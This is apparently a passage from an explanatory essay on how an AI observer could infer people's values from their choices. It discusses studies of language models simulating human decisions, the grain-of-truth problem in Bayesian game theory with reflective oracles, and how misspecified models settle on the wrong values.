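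Context also affects models' choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products. The average model picked the premium version more than twice as often when the purchase was described as a pleasure instead of a practical need. People shift in the same direction, and the theory tested in the paper is that they do so because they start to care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. Reasoning didn't reliably make models less sensitive to context, so an observer can't assume that a more capable model chooses more rationally.

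Games against people come closer to testing what models expect of others. In a "beauty contest", each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. If everybody picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice about 33. If everybody worked that out, the best choice would be about 22, and so on down to zero. A player who expects too much reasoning from the others picks too low a number and loses. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models including ChatGPT and Claude often lost in this way. Llama was an exception, according to *Strategizing with AI* (2025), a preprint of the study.

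The most recent evidence comes from *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026). They asked eight language models to answer as 1,000 different members of the public, each with characteristics such as age, income and education. One question was how an unexpected 10% fall in earnings would change the household's spending, with seven possible answers. Six of the eight models matched the spread of human answers less well than assigning equal probability to all seven answers would have.

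Saxena and colleagues also tested *decision models*, a newer type of system that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text. The four leading ones matched the spread of human answers better than every language model did. In a test based on real job applications, people's choices shifted gradually from one job to the other as the difference in pay changed. These decision models reproduced the gradual shift, but the language models predicted an abrupt switch, as if all applicants had the same tastes and a very high β. Ignoring differences in taste isn't quite the same error as overestimating rationality, because applicants who never make mistakes may still switch at different wages if they want different things.

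### Training a model on people's mistakes

A language model can learn to predict human errors from enough training examples. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) did this by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices.

Centaur predicted the choices of participants who weren't in its training data, and did so more accurately than existing psychological models. It also worked when the researchers changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure or moved to a new subject area. Much smaller models can learn to predict choices between gambles. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), a model with 2 billion parameters reached a mean squared error of 0.016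 on new problems after training on human choices. That is about a tenth of the error in Liu and colleagues' test with reasoning, although the two tests may not have used the same problems.

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind, and critics have attacked this claim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think and the same method could be fitted to data unrelated to thinking or even to people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also disputes that reproducing people's choices shows that a model works like a human mind. These criticisms matter to an observer who wants to know what people value, though they don't make Centaur's predictions less accurate.

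### Why a predicted mistake isn't labelled as one

Centaur estimates how likely a person is to make each choice. A perfect version would give the observer the person's whole policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a policy isn't enough to determine her values.

Suppose a woman turns down a coin toss that would win her $15 or lose her $10. On average she would gain $2.50 by accepting. A model trained on human choices may correctly predict her refusal, but the prediction would be the same whether or not she is making a mistake. She may want as much money as possible and be mistakenly exaggerating the loss, in which case an adviser should encourage her to accept. Or losing $10 may really bother her twice as much as winning $10 would please her, in which case she is right to refuse.

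Wang (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that the same pattern of choices between gambles can result from dislike of risk, dislike of losses, attention, rules of thumb, noise or a mixture of these. Asking a language model for an explanation doesn't identify the cause, because the model can produce a plausible explanation for any choice once it knows the outcome. Wang recommends experiments that separate the possible causes, for instance by changing whether people see an outcome as a gain or a loss.

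An experimenter could give the woman $10 first, then let her either keep it or trade it for a coin toss that pays $25 or nothing. Every outcome is $10 higher than in the first bet, and an extra $10 is unlikely to change her attitude to risk. If she now takes the bet, her choice probably depends on how the experimenter presents it. That would be good evidence that she reacts to losses as such, but it wouldn't show whether refusing the first bet or accepting the second was the mistake.

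Even in ordinary studies, researchers have to judge whether a choice reflects a mistake or a preference. In the original experiment on job applications, some people chose a job with less flexible hours even when it paid $5 an hour less. The economists attributed this to inattention, estimated that 25% to 30% of applicants were choosing at random, and corrected for this before calculating how much applicants valued flexibility. Their assumption is reasonable, but some of those applicants may have wanted a fixed routine. A model trained on the raw choices would learn how often people pick the less flexible job, but not which of them were paying attention.

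## Whether an imperfect model of people avoids the grain-of-truth problem

Most of the models so far assume the person acts without regard to the observer. But people who know that a system is learning from them may behave differently. Suppose the woman from the bakery has an assistant that orders her groceries and learns her tastes from what she buys. On some Fridays she walks past the bakery only because she expects that if she bought cake there, the assistant would add it to her weekly order. To predict her, the assistant must work out what she expects it to conclude, but its conclusions depend on how it predicts her.

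Game theorists call the difficulty behind this circle the *grain-of-truth problem*. An agent that learns about others by Bayes' rule needs a prior that gives positive probability to how they really behave, and this is hard to arrange when the others are reasoning about the agent in the same way. The 2022 proposal claims in a footnote to avoid the problem by not modelling the person as optimal, though it adds that a problem with priors remains.

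### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The problem goes back to *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), which studies players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees every move and has private beliefs about the other players' policies. She updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and always does what is best according to them. She doesn't need to know what the others want or assume that they play well.

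Kalai and Lehrer say that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the other player's chosen policy. They proved that if this holds for both players, the players will eventually predict each other accurately and their behaviour will come close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing policy alone.

If a player gives even a very small probability to her opponent's true policy, there is a limit to how often she can be unsure of his next move. Suppose she starts by giving that policy a probability of 1/1,024, and the policy never chooses at random. Her beliefs then give the sequence of moves he makes a probability of at least 1/1,024, however long the game lasts. Each time she gives his next move a probability of only one half, the probability of the whole sequence halves, so this can happen at most ten times. If she starts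 by giving his policy a probability of zero, there is no such limit.

A prior can also work without giving the exact truth a positive probability. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and an observer's prior is spread evenly over every bias from 0 to 1, the exact value 0.7 has probability zero. The observer still learns to expect heads about 70% of the time, because the prior covers the values near 0.7. Likewise, an observer learning a person's β doesn't need to give its exact value a positive probability, as long as the noisy-choice model is otherwise right about her.

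### Why the condition is hard to satisfy

In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and will then defect for good. Each player's best policy is to cooperate until the other is likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for good. This is the same kind of policy that each expects of the other, so both players' beliefs can contain a grain of truth.

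Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this fails if the players also consider tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player might expect a defection in round 10 and defect in that round herself, only to see the other player cooperate. If she now thinks she is facing tit for tat, she may do best to accept one round of retaliation and return to cooperation. But none of the policies she considered is ever the first to defect and then goes back to cooperating. If the other player reasons as she does, he may follow a policy she gave zero probability.

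She could add the new policy to her list, but the best response to the longer list may again be missing from it. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about. Two agents can't each be more powerful than the other. Listing every possible policy doesn't work either, because there are too many for a prior to give each one a positive probability.

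Computer programs run into the same difficulty when they try to predict each other by simulation. If each program runs the other to decide what to do, neither finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini asks himself what Westley would expect him to think, to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned.

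His problem has the structure of *matching pennies*, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match and the second wins if they differ. If both players followed fixed rules and predicted each other perfectly, each would always choose the winning side, which is impossible. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that for games like this, no set of policies can meet four demands at once. As Wyeth and colleagues restate them, the demands are:

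- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a policy after simple changes to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every random policy in the set, there is a deterministic one whose every move has at least some fixed probability under the random policy.
- The set always contains a nearly best response.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, found another obstacle when players don't know each other's payoffs. A perfectly rational player of matching pennies is willing to toss a coin only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Adding a small random amount to each payoff almost always makes one side better, and she then always plays that side. An opponent who learned to predict her choice would change his play to exploit it, which would make her prediction of him wrong.

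Foster and Young show that because of this feedback, the predicted and actual probabilities of a move can keep differing substantially. They conclude that in some games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other from their actions alone, whatever learning rule they use. This result is directly relevant to value inference, where the observer is trying to learn the other side's payoffs.

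### How reflective oracles solve the problem

Leike and colleagues constructed a large set of policies that includes best responses to the policies in it. They gave every program access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs do, including programs that consult the oracle.

A program can ask the oracle whether another program, given a certain input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if it does and no if the probability is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Some programs run forever without producing an output, and the oracle then determines which output the missing probability counts towards.

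The random answers prevent a paradox. A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer would always be false. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Its probability of outputting 1 then equals p, which is 1/2 here, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

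A player can now predict her opponent without running his program. She asks whether his probability of showing heads is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. After twenty questions, she knows the probability to within about one millionth.

She can also use the oracle to find her best response. Suppose heads is worth 0.7 to her and tails 0.4. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. The answer is yes, so she plays heads. If both sides were worth the same, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle's random answer would decide which side she plays. Her method is a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the same set as the policies she is trying to predict. The set is small enough for a prior to give every policy in it a positive probability,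 for instance by favouring short programs.

The construction doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results. It doesn't meet Nachbar's third demand, because the set contains a random policy that avoids matching any deterministic one. In round t, this policy does the opposite of what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because the oracle can make the payoffs from the two sides of the coin exactly equal, and because the construction doesn't allow arbitrary random changes to the payoffs.

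No computer can run a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate one. It lists all possible questions and gives provisional answers to the first question, then to the first two, and so on, with increasing precision. At each stage it runs the programs that the questions are about for a limited number of steps to check that they don't contradict its answers. If it can't find an answer that passes this check, it goes back and changes an earlier one. Leike and colleagues prove that the answers eventually settle, although the program can't determine how close its current answers are to the final ones.

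### When a grain of truth isn't enough

If the players also have to learn the rules of the game, a grain of truth no longer guarantees that they end up near an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example with two players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds out of three. The second player could win every round by showing tails, tails, heads instead. But under his prior, if he ever shows tails, he will very probably receive nothing from then on, so he never tries it and never finds out that he is wrong.

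The solution in the 2016 paper is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. This leads it to try actions it would reject if it followed only its best guess. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches one, even if none of them knew the game at the start. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the same solution.

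Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it focused on Thompson sampling. They construct a mixture of all the policies in the set and show that the set contains it. If each player expects the others to follow this mixture and plays a best response, Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold in any known repeated game that a computer can run. The players then approach an equilibrium without deliberately experimenting. Wyeth and colleagues also extend the method to any finite number of actions and to an agent that predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning it.

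Kosoy objects that many reflective oracles exist and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, so somebody would have to design the agents centrally to be compatible. Suppose two programs each query an oracle for the other's output and then output the same value. One reflective oracle can return 1 for both programs, and another can return 0 for both. Either oracle is right if both programs use it. But if the first program uses the first oracle and the second program uses the second, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so both oracles' predictions are wrong.

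Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify assuming that people share an oracle, though they speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

### What changes when the other side is an imperfect person

Kalai and Lehrer's players face a harder problem than the assistant does, because each must assign some probability to the strategy of someone who reasons as thoroughly as she does. The assistant only has to do this for the woman, who doesn't apply Bayes' rule to every possible program and stops thinking about the assistant after a step or two. If she stops at "it will think I like cake", an assistant that can reason one step further can predict her without circular reasoning.

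She doesn't need to share an oracle with it either. The set of policies in the 2016 paper contains every policy an ordinary computer program can follow, which presumably includes hers. Wyeth and colleagues expect their convergence results to hold even if the agent's environment doesn't use the oracle, provided the agent's prior covers that environment.

The footnote is therefore right that the problem becomes easier if the person isn't optimal. The proposal's formula also avoids ruling people out, unlike the assumption that they never err. The intelligence score g can't be negative, so the factor 2^g is never less than one, however badly the person serves a utility function. A likelihood that falls at high scores has the same advantage, provided it never reaches zero.

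The noisy-choice model also gives every action a positive probability at any finite β, so this isn't unique to the intelligence score. Noise also weakens the feedback that Foster and Young describe. Suppose a player of matching pennies wins one unit when the coins match and believes her opponent will show heads 51% of the time. If she is perfectly rational, she always shows heads. If she chooses noisily with β = 1, she shows heads 50.5% of the time. A small change in her expectations then has only a small effect on her behaviour, so her opponent's prediction of her stays nearly correct. With β = 100, she would show heads 88% of the time, which is much closer to the abrupt switch of a perfectly rational player.

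But the footnote concerns only the step from the person's policy to her utility function. The observer gets the policy from its world model, which must still give positive probability to how she really behaves. The world may also contain other AI systems as powerful as the observer, which bring back the original problem. Kosoy makes this point about AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent whose prior covers every world that a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, so its prior leaves out any world containing another AIXI. The scholars don't say which problem of priors they meant, but the intelligence score leaves this one unsolved.

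### How the observer can settle on the wrong values

Kalai and Lehrer's players only need to predict each other, because their payoffs depend on what everyone does and not on why. An observer that wants to help someone also needs to know which utility function led to her behaviour. Its prior must therefore give positive probability to the combination of her true utility function and the way she acts on it. A likelihood that is positive for every policy is not enough, because the observer may consider both her true utility function and her actual policy possible, yet be wrong about how likely that utility function is to lead to that policy.

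The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that if a Bayesian considers only wrong models, the posterior concentrates on whichever is closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as independent observations accumulate. This model predicts best among those considered, but it may attribute the wrong values to the person.

Suppose a man wants to go running before work and values a run one unit more than staying in bed, but he gets up on only one morning in five. The observer considers two utility functions, Run and Bed, which each favour the named option by one unit. It assumes noisy choice with β = 1, so it expects him to get up on 73% of mornings under Run and 27% under Bed. Both figures are wrong, but 27% is much closer to the actual 20%. The divergence is 0.02 bits per morning for Bed and 0.88 for Run.

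The table shows what the observer believes if it starts out favouring Run by 1,000 to 1. The last column is calculated with the 2^g rule, assuming that every sequence of choices is equally likely among random policies.

| Mornings | Runs | Noisy choice | 2^g rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Run, 2.5 to 1 | Run, 55 to 1 |
| 30 | 6 | Bed, 66,000 to 1 | Bed, 1.4 to 1 |
| 60 | 12 | Bed, 4 trillion to 1 | Bed, 630 to 1 |

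The observer never rules out Run and starts with a strong belief in the right answer, but it still ends up confident that he would rather stay in bed. With the 2^g rule, it reaches the same conclusion more slowly. A likelihood that falls at very high scores wouldn't correct this, just as it wouldn't for the woman who bought cake on seven days out of ten.

Adding the true hypothesis to the observer's list helps, but it may take a long time. Suppose the observer also considers that the man wants to run but gives in to the warm bed on four mornings out of five. This hypothesis predicts exactly how often he gets up, but Bed predicts it almost as well. If the observer initially finds the new hypothesis 1,000 times less likely than Bed, it needs about 540 mornings to find them equally likely. If the observer can also adjust how much the man prefers his bed, it can explain his behaviour equally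 well with a preference of 1.4 units for staying in bed, which also predicts that he gets up 20% of the time. More mornings can't separate these two explanations, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

Berk's result also allows for ties. If the man gets up on half of all mornings at random, Run and Bed are equally far from the truth, and each morning multiplies or divides the odds between them by 2.7. After 100 mornings, there is a 48% chance that luck alone has made the observer almost certain of one of them, with odds of about 3,000 to 1 or more.

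Steinhardt and Evans ran a similar test on a simulated procrastinator who had nine days to finish a tedious task and did it on the last. One observer assumed that she chose rationally apart from noise, and learned the amount of noise from her behaviour. After six days it was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she finished it, the observer attributed all her behaviour to noise and returned to roughly its initial beliefs. Another observer also considered that she might discount the future hyperbolically, as she in fact did, and this kept it from ever becoming confident that she didn't care.

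They also describe how a model can be wrong about someone's values and still predict her behaviour accurately. In their example, someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly on 99% of days. An observer who knows about the goal could be right every day, but a small error about how the work leads to the goal could bring that observer's accuracy below 99%. By Berk's standard, the model with the wrong values would then be the closer one.

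Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to reply that an observer who understands her goal could also predict the details of how she works, but they point out that simple models have sometimes predicted better than more sophisticated ones. For years, language models that ignored grammar predicted the next word better than models built on it. They suggest that the observer might focus on the predictions most closely tied to what the person wants, such as what she does on day 100. The observer would first need some idea of which predictions those are.

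### Scoring a person in a world that contains the observer

The intelligence score also reintroduces the circularity that the footnote was meant to avoid. The observer computes this score, g, by averaging over possible worlds, and if the woman has an assistant, those worlds contain the assistant.

Suppose the assistant is scoring the policy of never buying cake. Under the Weight function, the policy's score depends on whether the grocery order includes cake. That depends on what the assistant infers about someone who never buys cake, and it makes this inference by computing g. Treating the woman as imperfect doesn't help, because the circularity arises through the assistant's own behaviour.

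The assistant could stop after a fixed number of rounds, for instance by using last week's conclusions to predict this week's order. It could also score the woman only in worlds where it doesn't exist, much as Kosoy's protocol looks for the values the user had before the AI started. But then it would misread behaviour that its own presence had caused. She avoids the bakery to keep cake out of her groceries, but in a world without the assistant she would seem simply to be avoiding cake.

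A reflective oracle could give the assistant a self-consistent answer, but there may be more than one. Suppose half of all random policies buy cake, and the assistant considers only Cake and Weight, which it thinks equally likely. It sends a cake to anyone who doesn't buy one but seems to want one. A cake from the assistant is free, so it is better than a bought one under Cake, while the two are equally bad under Weight.

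If the assistant concludes that people who never buy cake want it, it sends them cake, so not buying is the best way to get cake. The woman who never buys scores 1 under Cake and 0 under Weight, because she ends up with cake whatever she does. The assistant therefore favours Cake by 2 to 1, as it had assumed. If it concludes that such people don't want cake, it sends none. Not buying is then the best way to avoid cake, so she scores 1 under Weight and 0 under Cake. The assistant now favours Weight by 2 to 1, again as it had assumed.

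The same behaviour thus supports opposite conclusions, depending on which one the assistant starts from. The assistant could learn more by sending a cake and seeing whether she eats it, but it never sends one if it has already concluded that she doesn't want cake.
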